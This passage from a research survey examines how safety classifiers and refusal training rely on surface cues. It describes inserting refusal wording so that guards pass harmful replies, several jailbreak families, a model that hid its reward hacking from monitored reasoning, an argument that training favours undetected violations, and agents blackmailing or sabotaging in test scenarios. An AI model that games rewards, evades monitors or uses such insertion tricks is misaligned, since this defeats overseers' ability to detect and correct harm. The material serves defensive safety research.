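Qwen tried to address the problem by pairing unsafe prompts in its training data with safe ones of similar form. One example pairs a question about making a bomb with one about making a cake. This pair should stop the guard from treating "make" as a cue, but "bomb" is still a perfect cue. XSTest's pairs are harder because the alarming word appears in both the safe and the unsafe prompt.

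Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, instead trained six guards to score paraphrases of the same reply alike. Their loss is

loss = (1/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂|

where pᵢ is the guard's probability that paraphrase i is safe and p̂ is a shared target. Using the average score as the target pushed the guards towards calling everything safe, and accuracy fell. The researchers therefore chose a higher or lower target depending on how the scores were skewed. This made verdicts more consistent for all six guards and slightly improved the accuracy of five.

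As with chat models, a guard can be consistent and still wrong. For the larger version of ShieldGemma, a guard from Google, the average rate at which paraphrasing changed a verdict fell from 29.8% to 15.7%, but accuracy on a separate benchmark rose only from 47.7% to 49.1%. When tested on new writing styles, all six guards changed fewer of their confident "unsafe" verdicts, but three changed more of their confident "safe" ones.

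### Refusal wording in replies

Guards that classify replies can learn a different cue, which is whether the reply is a refusal. To build WildGuard's training data, Rao and colleagues told language models either to refuse each prompt or to comply with it. *When Refusal Looks Safe* found that, for harmful prompts, all 10,651 refusals were labeled harmless, while 78% of the other 10,635 replies were labeled harmful. In the training data of GuardReasoner, a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled harmful.

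It is correct to label a plain refusal harmless, but a reply can contain a refusal and still give harmful instructions. The guard's training data has almost no such replies, so the guard can learn to treat any reply with refusal wording as harmless. Chat models can learn a similar shortcut and refuse requests because of harmless wording.

The researchers tested this by inserting a short refusal into harmful replies and leaving everything else unchanged. They tried a plain refusal, one with an apology and one with a friendly greeting. The guard fails on a harmful reply if it caught the original but passed at least one of the three versions with a refusal added. As controls, the researchers inserted three sentences that didn't refuse anything. The table gives results for text inserted at the start of the reply, as percentages of the 282 harmful replies in WildGuardTest.

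| Guard | Caught originally | Failures with a refusal | Failures with control text |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4 | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1 | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5 | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.2 | 18.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.4 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 76.6 | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.2 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 71.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
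| Nemotron Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.9 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

These rates understate the problem because adding a refusal can't make a guard miss a reply it had already missed. WildGuard caught 67.4% of the harmful replies, but it missed more than half of those once refusals were added. Adding the control text caused almost no misses, so the cause is not extra text in general. For the guards at the bottom of the table, refusals caused only slightly more misses than the control text did.

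The shortcut persists when the refusal comes at the end of the reply. In that position, WildGuard's failure rate reached 59.4% on the Aegis2.0 test set, and Llama Guard 3 1B's reached 39.1%. This effect also differs from that of a refusal prefix in generation, which changes what a model writes next, because here the harmful text is already fixed.

WildGuard failed more often when the inserted refusal was more complete. A fragment of the plain refusal caused failures on 5% of replies, the whole sentence on 21%, and the version with an apology on 38%. The guards often changed their harmfulness verdict without mistaking the whole reply for a refusal. Five of them also predict whether a reply refuses the request. When an inserted refusal changed the harmfulness verdict, the refusal prediction changed too in only 19% of cases for Qwen3Guard 8B and 66% for GuardReasoner 1B.

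Some newer guards have the same weakness. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) put a nominal refusal in front of harmful replies. This reversed 8.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts, but only 0.3% of those from OpenAI's guard gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. It also reversed 19.9% of those from GPT-4o-mini, a general model prompted to act as a judge. A stricter prompt that told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and grade only the harmful content cut this to 1.7%. The added text also framed the answer as hypothetical, so the refusal may not account for the whole effect.

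These errors could distort comparisons between defences. A judge with this shortcut would count some of Lyu and colleagues' successful insertion attacks as failures. A chat model rewarded by such a guard could also learn to add refusals to its harmful answers.

### Sparse complementary masking

*When Refusal Looks Safe* also tests a repair called sparse complementary masking. It adapts a technique from Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, who used on/off gates to find small sets of components behind refusals and hidden backdoors. The repair comes after the guard's ordinary training. It freezes the guard's weights and learns only which attention heads and MLP neurons to remove:

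1. The researchers collect about 300 cases from WildGuard's training data in which a refusal at the start of a harmful reply changes the guard's verdict to harmless. They add 75 ordinary refusals and 75 ordinary complying replies, with the guard's original outputs as targets.
2. Each head and neuron gets a gate controlled by a learnable number t. The gate is 1 if σ(t) is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A hard switch has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of σ(t) instead.
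3. The gates define two versions of the guard. The retained branch keeps the components whose gate is 1, and the complementary branch keeps the others. Each head or neuron therefore belongs to exactly one branch, while both branches share the rest of the model.
4. Training adjusts the gates to minimise a loss with three parts.
5. The researchers set the weights of the components in the complementary branch to zero. The finished guard needs no gates and no extra computation.

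The loss is

loss = 10 · L_correct + L_shortcut + 10 · L_sparse

L_correct is low when the retained branch reproduces the guard's normal outputs, and L_shortcut is low when the complementary branch reproduces the mistaken verdicts. L_sparse penalises the size of the complementary branch, which could otherwise include useful components too. Suppose one neuron responds to apologies and pushes the verdict towards harmless. Moving it to the complementary branch lowers L_shortcut, barely affects L_correct and adds little to L_sparse, so training removes it from the retained branch.

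GuardReasoner needs a different contrast because its reasoning varies between inputs. For each harmful reply, the researchers pair a refusal that fooled the guard with one that did not. Both inputs then contain a refusal and differ mainly in whether the guard made the mistake.

The researchers applied masking to seven guards, leaving out the two Nemotron guards because they had little to fix. The table shows average failure rates, in percent, before and after masking. Training used only refusals that appear at the start of replies in WildGuard's data.

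| Test set | Refusal at start | Refusal in middle | Refusal at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.39 → 3.44 | 7.66 → 2.28 | 12.17 → 2.82 |
| Aegis2.0 test set | 20.35 → 4.14 | 19.73 → 5.23 | 25.34 → 6.31 |
| BeaverTails | 17.00 → 4.00 | 16.76 → 4.20 | 18.30 → 4.33 |

Failures fell by about 70% to 80% in every column, so the guards seem to use many of the same components wherever the refusal appears. GuardReasoner 1B was the only guard whose failure rate rose in any column. With the refusal at the end of WildGuardTest replies, its rate went from 5.34% to 5.67%, a difference of one reply. These tests reused the three refusals from training, so they measure transfer to new positions and data sets but not to new wording.

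For WildGuard, the method removed 8.6% of the components. Removing only heads left a failure rate of 16.0%. Removing only neurons reduced the failure rate to zero but also cut the guard's detection of unaltered harmful replies from 67% to 30%. Removing both left a failure rate of 2.9% and slightly improved detection, to 72%.

Part of the average gain comes from guards becoming more likely to label any reply harmful. The published scores for WildGuardTest imply that the guards flagged 5.8% of harmless replies on average, up from 3.7%. For Llama Guard 3 1B, the share rose from 5.6% to 11.9%. A possible cause is that every mistaken verdict in the training examples is "harmless". The complementary branch can reproduce these verdicts by gathering components that favour "harmless" in general, whether or not they respond to refusals.

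A lower threshold can't explain most of WildGuard's improvement, however. Before masking, WildGuard caught about 30% of harmful replies with an added refusal, whichever refusal the researchers used. After masking, it caught 69%, while its detection of unaltered replies changed far less. For Llama Guard 3 1B, detection of harmful replies with an added refusal rose from 46% to 77%, but detection of unaltered replies also rose, from 64% to 77%. The threshold therefore probably explains much more of that guard's gain. Comparing each masked guard with the original at a matching threshold would show how much of the gain is due to the threshold.

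Masking made the guards slightly worse at recognising real refusals. The five guards that predict refusals identified 96.9% of them on average, down from 98.9%. WildGuard had the largest drop, from 98.0% to 93.1%. F1, which also penalises mistaking complying replies for refusals, changed by at most 2.1 points for any guard. The guards can evidently recognise a refusal without treating it as proof that the whole reply is harmless.

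This success is consistent with Tasawong and colleagues' argument that guards must learn the intended features. Masking targets harmful replies that the guard judged correctly before someone added a refusal, so the guard had already learned enough to detect the harm. It gives no comparable help with harmful replies that a guard misses even without a refusal. For WildGuard, these are about a third of the harmful replies in WildGuardTest.

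### More varied safe replies

The two Nemotron guards had failure rates near 5% without masking. One was trained on the Aegis2.0 data and the other on a version with added reasoning. The older model that wrote most of the Aegis2.0 replies rarely refused, so Ghosh and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-27B to write 5,200 more safe replies to harmful requests. Some refuse directly, while others offer different help, explain the possible harm or steer the conversation to a safer topic. Because the safe replies vary, a guard can't identify all of them by looking for a stock refusal.

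The varied replies may plausibly have prevented the shortcut, but the comparison does not isolate their effect. Aegis2.0 has different prompts and labels from WildGuard's data, and the guards differ in size and starting model. Llama Guard 3 8B and Qwen3Guard 8B had failure rates of about 6%, but their developers have not disclosed enough about the training data to show whether it was similarly varied. Aegis2.0 also still labels refusals as safe, so the new replies make refusal wording a less complete cue but do not include harmful replies that contain it.

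A better test would train the same model with and without the 5,200 replies, then compare how the two versions classify harmful text with refusals inserted. Ghosh and colleagues trained such a pair but compared only ordinary detection scores. The extra data raised the F1 score for replies on XSTest from 0.847 to 0.883 and lowered it on WildGuardTest from 0.771 to 0.757. These scores don't measure reliance on refusal wording, and *When Refusal Looks Safe* did not test the version trained without the extra replies.

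Varied replies also don't remove shortcuts in the prompts. NemoGuard was trained on Aegis2.0 too, and it classified 135 harmful prompts as safe after Tasawong and colleagues added words associated with harmless prompts.

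## Do the gains hold against new kinds of attack?

Auxiliary objectives for chat models have as mixed a record as the repairs to guard models, and there are two ways to interpret it.

On one view, an objective that makes decisions depend on intent should also stop attacks nobody has invented yet. An attacker can change the wording, language or format of the house question, but the attack only succeeds if the reply explains how to blow up a house. On the other view, each objective only makes one cue less useful, so the model learns to rely on the next easiest cue and attackers switch to methods that still work.

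Both outcomes are possible in the toy model of gradient starvation. Suppose an objective cuts the phrase's contribution to the refusal score from 4.5 to 1 and raises the contribution of intent from 0.5 to 4. A harmful request in mild words then scores 3, which gives a 95% chance of refusal, in any format where the model can still recognise the intent. But if every harmful request in training came inside a story and no harmless one did, the model could learn to give those 4 points to the story format instead. It would then refuse stories and remain as vulnerable to ciphers as before.

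The two views predict different results on four tests:

| Test | If the model relies more on intent | If the weak point has moved |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen attack families | Success falls even for attacks unlike those in training | Success falls for similar attacks and stays level or rises for others |
| Adaptive attacks | Attackers succeed less often and need more effort | Attackers find another route at little extra cost |
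| Over-refusal | Stays level or falls while attack success falls | Rises, especially for harmless requests that contain the new cue |
| Later fine-tuning | Harmless training data does little damage | Refusals disappear quickly |

Later fine-tuning is the least informative of these tests. Zhao and colleagues found that a model can keep an accurate internal representation of harm but stop acting on it, so a loss of refusals doesn't show that the original decision depended on a surface cue.

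### Which attacks each method faced

The next table compares the main methods. One of them, from *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is a version of latent adversarial training that disturbs a model's activations during training instead of showing it attack prompts. "Fixed" means the main tests used ready-made attack prompts. "Search" means they included attacks tuned by a general search procedure, such as optimised suffixes. "Adaptive" means the attacker worked against the defended model.

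| Method | Source | Attacks in training | Attacks held out | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples | Qi and colleagues | Prefilled replies | Optimised suffixes | Search |
| "Sorry" at every position | *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* | Harmful reply openings | Code, rewording, role-play, cipher, template removal, AutoDAN | Search |
| Worst-case insertion | Lyu and colleagues | Harmful text inside refusals | Prefilled replies, optimised suffixes, rewording | Search |
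| Decision line | Ma and colleagues | Five multi-turn attacks | Human-written multi-turn attacks, prefilled replies | Fixed |
| DeShortcut-Align | Liu, Sun and colleagues | Template removal | Rewording, optimised suffixes | Search |
| AIR | Wang, Yao and colleagues | Jailbreak templates | Prompts from other generators | Fixed |
| Output and activation consistency | Irpan and colleagues | Role-play, prefixes and suffixes, long lists | Mixed with familiar attacks | Fixed |
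| On-policy consistency | Han and colleagues | Role-play and fiction | New requests in the same family | Adaptive |
| A-GCRT | Wu and colleagues | Seven kinds of wrapper | Ciphers, AutoDAN, persona prompts and others | Search |
| Classification token | Li and Kim | None | Prefilled replies, optimised suffixes, AutoDAN, nested stories | Search |
| Head dropout | Huang and colleagues | None | AutoDAN, optimised suffixes, probability-guided prompts | Search |
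| Position gap | Wang, Jiang and colleagues | None | Attacks on password checkers | Fixed |
| Rotated embeddings | Zverev and colleagues | None | Prompt injections | Fixed |
| Role vectors at every layer | Kariyappa and Suh | Two handwritten injections | Two other handwritten injections, optimised injections | Search |
| Attention gates | Shilov and colleagues | SecAlign's injections | Injections from trained attackers | Adaptive |
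| Target-free latent training | Chen and colleagues | None | Optimised suffixes, rewording, AutoDAN, code, other languages and others | Search |

Most of these methods reduced the success of attacks absent from training, which is hard to explain if each objective blocks only one route of attack. The method that trains "sorry" at every position generalized most broadly, since it protected against code and rewording attacks, which look nothing like its training data. But some of that protection came with a large rise in over-refusal, which further training on harmless questions reduced.

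Attacks held out of training can still be of the same kind as the training attacks. The unseen persona prompts in A-GCRT's tests resembled its training wrappers, and Ma and colleagues' human-written attacks spread the request over several messages, as their training attacks did. In both cases the protection weakened but didn't disappear as the test attacks became less like the training data.

In other cases, the weak point clearly moved. Under GRPO, training with matched harmless requests made DeShortcut-Align's model less sensitive to keywords but doubled its dependence on the template. Gemma was more vulnerable to short prefilled replies after insertion training than after recovery training. Models trained to respect roles relied first on task type and then on position.

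The over-refusal results are more encouraging. After A-GCRT, Llama and Mistral got better at telling XSTest's harmful questions from its harmless ones, while attack success fell by more than two thirds. But both models refused more of OR-Bench-Hard's harmless requests, so it isn't clear that their judgement improved on that benchmark.

### Attackers who know the defence

Adaptive evaluations, including *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and Shilov and colleagues' 2026 tests of SecAlign, found that attackers could often get past published defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks.

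This makes the "Search" entries in the table less reassuring than they look. Prompts tuned against the original model can fail on the defended one simply because the weights have changed, as Li and Kim's AutoDAN prompts did. Unless the researchers repeat the search against each trained model, they can't tell whether an attack failed because the model makes better safety decisions or because the prompts were tuned to different weights.

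A successful adaptive attack doesn't show which feature the model uses. Even a model that judges intent correctly 99% of the time makes errors, and a long enough search can find them. Comparing the effort an attack needs before and after training, and examining what the successful prompts have in common, would be more informative. If nearly all of them avoid one kind of wording, the model probably still relies on that wording. If they succeed only by hiding what the user wants, the objective has made attacks harder in the intended way, because rewording a request is no longer enough.

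Shilov and colleagues' tests of their attention gates come closest to this, because they measured how much extra computation an optimised attack needed. Han and colleagues' adaptive test used only the kind of scenario the model had trained on.

### Training against disturbed activations

Every attack through the prompt has to change the model's activations before it can change the reply. Latent adversarial training therefore searches for a change to the activations that makes the model answer a harmful request, then trains the model to refuse despite that change. If one such change resembles the effect of many attack prompts, the model could become resistant to all of them without being trained on any.

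The disturbance is a vector ε added to the activations h at one layer:

h′ = h + λ · ε/‖ε‖

where λ sets its strength. The older, targeted version chooses ε to maximise the probability of a fixed harmful reply. Another version removes the refusal direction. Chen and colleagues argue that both produce much the same misbehaviour each time, usually direct compliance, whereas real attacks also lead models to answer in code, in character or in another language.

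Their target-free version searches for 64 disturbances at once and doesn't specify what the model should write. It adds each disturbance vₖ at layer 10 and measures how far the activations at layer 20 move, averaged over eight harmful requests. Writing cₖ for this average shift, it then maximises

‖C‖* where C = [c₁, …, c₆₄]

The nuclear norm ‖C‖* is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the shifts extend in each independent direction. For two disturbances whose average shifts each have length 1, the norm is √2 (about 1.41) if the shifts point the same way and 2 if they are perpendicular. The objective therefore favours disturbances whose average shifts point in different directions. It also favours disturbances that have a consistent effect across requests, because opposite shifts cancel out in the average.

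After this search, training minimises

loss = E[ −log π(r | x, vₖ) ] + E[ Σₜ KL( π₀(· | x′, y′₁…y′ₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x′, y′₁…y′ₜ₋₁, vₖ) ) ]

The first term trains the model to give the refusal r to a harmful request x under each disturbance. The second term keeps the model's predictions on harmless requests x′ under the same disturbances close to those of the original model π₀ without them. Because the disturbances accompany both harmful and harmless requests, the model can't learn to treat them as a cue for refusal. Head dropout lacks this protection because it disables heads only on harmful requests.

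Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 plain harmful requests, 1,000 ordinary conversations and 1,000 harmless requests from OR-Bench that resemble harmful ones. They tested seven attacks and used the StrongREJECT judge to score how harmful the replies were. The first column of the table is an average computed from their seven results, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer. The table also shows the percentage of harmless OR-Bench requests that each model refused.

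| Model and training | Seven attacks | Optimised suffix | Tree of rewordings (TAP) | Request disguised as code | Harmless refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 29.4 | 49.9 | 34.3 | 23.3 | 5.6 |
| + targeted | 10.2 | 6.9 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 21.5 |
| + target-free | 4.1 | 1.3 | 11.6 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 15.7 | 29.8 | 21.2 | 22.3 | 10.0 |
| + targeted | 6.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 19.2 | 38.4 |
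| + target-free | 4.2 | 2.2 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 50.8 | 63.3 | 65.5 | 25.9 | 1.2 |
| + targeted | 12.7 | 9.7 | 19.3 | 22.8 | 4.7 |
| + target-free | 5.3 | 3.2 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 4.2 |

The two versions differ most on the code attack. Targeted training hardly affected the attack's score, while target-free training cut it by about two thirds. On all three models, the target-free version was also less likely than the targeted one to refuse harmless requests, so it must have improved something other than the threshold for refusing.

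The target-free models, though, refused harmless requests about two to three times as often as the original models did. The true increase may be larger, because the training data included harmless requests from the same benchmark.

An ablation on Qwen suggests that variety matters. Training with the 64 most dissimilar disturbances from a set of 512 worked as well as training with all 512, and both worked better than training with one targeted disturbance. Fine-tuning on the same refusals without any disturbance reached the lowest training loss but left the model much more vulnerable. The head-dropout experiments should have included a control like this.

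Chen and colleagues conclude that the result depends on the range of misbehaviour covered rather than the number of disturbances. This is probably true, but comparing with 64 similar disturbances would test it more directly.

These disturbances may be unable to imitate some attacks. Adding a vector reaches only nearby activations along straight lines, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real jailbreaks probably have more complicated effects. The tree of rewordings had the highest remaining score on Qwen and Mistral. One possible explanation is that training a model to refuse under a disturbance helps less when the model does not detect the harm, since Chua and colleagues had found that model-written rewording suppresses a model's harmfulness signal. It is also unclear whether the researchers repeated the suffix search against each trained model, which affects how far the very low scores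 in that column can be trusted.

### What two AI laboratories found

A safety objective can also appear to work because it changes the evidence researchers use to judge it. Google found an example in a small training run, not part of any production model, where a penalty for reward hacking accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well.

According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related words in the reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training signal didn't cover the reasoning, the vocabulary stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

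If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it discussed openly fell only from 89 to 80. A researcher who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was hacking more.

This is only indirect evidence about input features, because the penalty acted on the model's output and nobody measured which part of the prompt the model relied on. But it illustrates a problem with testing an objective on the quantity it trains. DeShortcut-Align's small template gap, for example, shows that training changed the gap, but other tests are needed to show that the model judges intent.

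*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such failures. It considers an agent that earns reward for completing a task and loses reward when an imperfect monitor detects a broken rule. Suppose breaking a rule raises the reward from 4 to 10, and the penalty for detection is 20. With a 20% chance of detection, breaking the rule has an expected reward of 6, so training favours it. With a 40% chance, the expected reward is 2, and obeying earns more. So training also favours anything that lowers the chance of detection.

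Baum adds that an agent may learn to respect rules only in situations that resemble alignment training. If so, the agent would rely on signs of a safety exercise as a surface cue, and extra safety data with the same signs could strengthen that reliance. Baum is arguing from incentives, not reporting measurements of a model, but none of the methods in the comparison table targets this cue.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested how far safety training carries over to fictional scenarios that tempt an AI agent to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model resisted the temptation, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the training replies also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such replies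 lowered it to about 1%.

Training the model to advise users who face ethical dilemmas worked as well on the test as training it on cases like the test, and took one twenty-eighth of the text. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model doesn't act through tools. On separate automated audits, the model trained to give advice had the best overall score, while training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour.

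The advice data differed both in its distance from the test and in its replies, which Claude had rewritten to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how the model should behave and why. Without this rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, barely below the original rate. The reasoning in the replies therefore seems to matter a great deal, much as Kim and Kim found when they replaced stock refusals with reasons.

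These experiments changed the training text instead of adding a loss term, and they measured an agent's misconduct instead of refusals, so most of them bear on input features only indirectly. Two of the smaller experiments are more relevant:

- Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a research-sabotage scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. The name should make no difference to whether sabotage is acceptable, so it acted as a surface cue.
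- Adding unused tools and more varied system prompts to the training conversations, with the user's request unchanged, led to a small but significant speed-up in improvement on the temptation scenarios. This works like putting one request in several wrappers, although some of the new system prompts also tried to justify the request and so weren't irrelevant to it.

Kutasov and colleagues' results partly support the hopeful view, since they show that safety training can improve behaviour in situations that look very different from the training data. But a low misbehaviour score on familiar tests is weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere, because the model trained most on the test scenarios had nearly stopped misbehaving in those scenarios but not in others.

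### Is the necessary information in the input?

An objective can only teach a model to use information it receives. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that agents often lack the information they need to make safety decisions. Li and Zhao accept refusal training for harmful content, because the harm is in the text the model would write. But the harm of an action, such as deleting a record, depends on whether the user authorised it.

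In their notation, an action a is over-privileged when

auth(a) ⊄ A

where auth(a) is the authority that the action uses and A is the authority that the user granted. If A doesn't appear in the prompt, no loss can make the model use it. Suppose users authorised 70% of a set of deletion requests that all have identical text and context. Any rule that reads only the text must treat them alike, so it will get at least 30% of them wrong. More training can't reduce that error.

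The usual scores record only whether an agent refused or complied, so they also can't detect when it uses a tool with more authority than the task needs. An agent that completes a harmless task gets the same score whether its tool can access one folder or the whole account. Li and Zhao cite experiments in which models without special defences kept to the least authority necessary on fewer than 15% of requests, even though nobody was attacking them.

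Their other evidence that the model lacks information is less convincing. They cite a defence-trained model that carried out 78% of a set of injected requests that lacked the usual attack wording. In their example, the injected request presents deleting a user's account as a demonstration, and the undefended model refused it. Both models read the same text, so it must have contained enough information for a model to refuse. The defence had taught its model to look for attack wording, which is an ordinary shortcut.

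Li and Zhao also claim that no objective based on inputs and outputs can make actions safe. This holds only when the input doesn't show what the agent may do or where each piece of text came from. An operator can state the agent's permissions in the system prompt, and software can mark which text came from an email. Attention gates use such marks, and they greatly reduced the success of adaptive injections. Li and Zhao object that giving untrusted input a special role requires someone to identify the attack first. That criticism is fair for methods that label only the injected sentence, but software can label a whole email without knowing whether it contains an attack.

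When software has an exact record of what the user has authorised, it makes more sense to enforce that limit outside the model, as Li and Zhao recommend. A check that blocks access to folders the user hasn't authorised can't learn a shortcut. The model still has to judge cases that the limit doesn't cover, such as whether to forward an invoice to someone the user normally deals with.

Chat models face a milder version of the problem. A demolition engineer and an arsonist could type the same question about destroying a house. Li and Zhao avoid this difficulty by judging harm by the answer, but the same answer may be routine for one reader and dangerous for another. Training can therefore target intent only as far as the request and its context reveal it. For some requests, developers still have to decide whether it is worse to refuse a legitimate user or help a malicious one, whatever auxiliary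 objective they use.

### Does safety have to start in pretraining?

A second reason not to rely on a late loss term is that it works on features the model learned much earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended values, after pretraining but before alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on the documents. The same auxiliary objective might likewise lead one model to rely on intent and another to rely on a cue, because they started with different features.

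Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Beyond Safe Data*, arguing that developers should build safety into pretraining itself because removing harmful text is not enough: a model can still work out harmful answers from harmless facts. They tested this in an artificial world of drugs and outcomes, with models of 135 million parameters. Stating a drug's effects counted as harmless, even if it caused heart failure, but telling a user which drug would cause heart failure counted as harmful.

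The next table shows results for four ways of preparing the pretraining data. The first two number columns are attack success rates, and the last is accuracy on safe questions, where the paper's text gives it. All values are percentages.

| Pretraining data | Prefilled replies | After harmless fine-tuning | Safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6 | 43.2 | – |
| Harmful statements rewritten | 43.0 | 62.0 | – |
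| All harmful outcomes removed | Near 0 | Near 0 | 53.9 |
| Harmful statements removed, safety labels added | 7.6 | 2.2 | 75.0 |

The models could evidently reverse a harmless statement to produce a harmful answer. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome prevented this but also made the models much worse at answering safe questions.

The safety labels in the bottom row come from safety reflection pretraining, the paper's proposed method. Software splits each document into pieces of about 100 words, and a small guard model labels each piece as safe or unsafe. In the training text, each piece is followed by its label, and unsafe pieces are also followed by the end-of-text token, so the model learns to judge what it has just written and to stop if the judgement is "unsafe". Fine-tuning later uses the same format, with a judgement of the user's request at the start of each reply.

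Li, Tang and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of web text. They compared it with a model trained on the labels only during fine-tuning, to isolate the effect of pretraining. Introducing the labels during pretraining raised the share of unsafe replies that the model identified from 80.4% to 91.2%. The share of its "unsafe" verdicts that were correct fell from 97.8% to 94.9%, so a small part of the gain could come from a lower threshold for labelling replies unsafe. Models trained on the labels from pretraining also resisted prefilled replies and optimised suffixes better at every size from 135 million to 4 billion parameters.

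This is good evidence that an early start helps, but it doesn't show that the model learned to recognize intent. All the labels came from the smallest version of Qwen3Guard, which can miss harmful text when refusals are inserted into it. Pretraining on these labels could spread the guard's shortcuts through a very large amount of data, which might make them hard to remove with later training.

Early training also did not make safety permanent. In the main fine-tuning tests, the provider mixed a very small sample of its own earlier fine-tuning data, for example 30 items, into the customer's data and changed the chat template so that each reply opened with the marker for a safety judgement. Attack success was then 0% after harmless fine-tuning and 7% after harmful fine-tuning, compared with 20.75% and 79.5% without those two measures. Much of the protection therefore depended on a template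 marker that the provider controlled, and the marker does not help once someone else has the weights.

Pretraining seems to affect which features are easy to use and how long safety lasts, but an objective added afterwards can still change which features the model relies on. Lu and colleagues found that the similarity between harmful prompts and alarming but harmless ones came from pretraining, yet a contrastive training stage that took less than a minute reduced it substantially.
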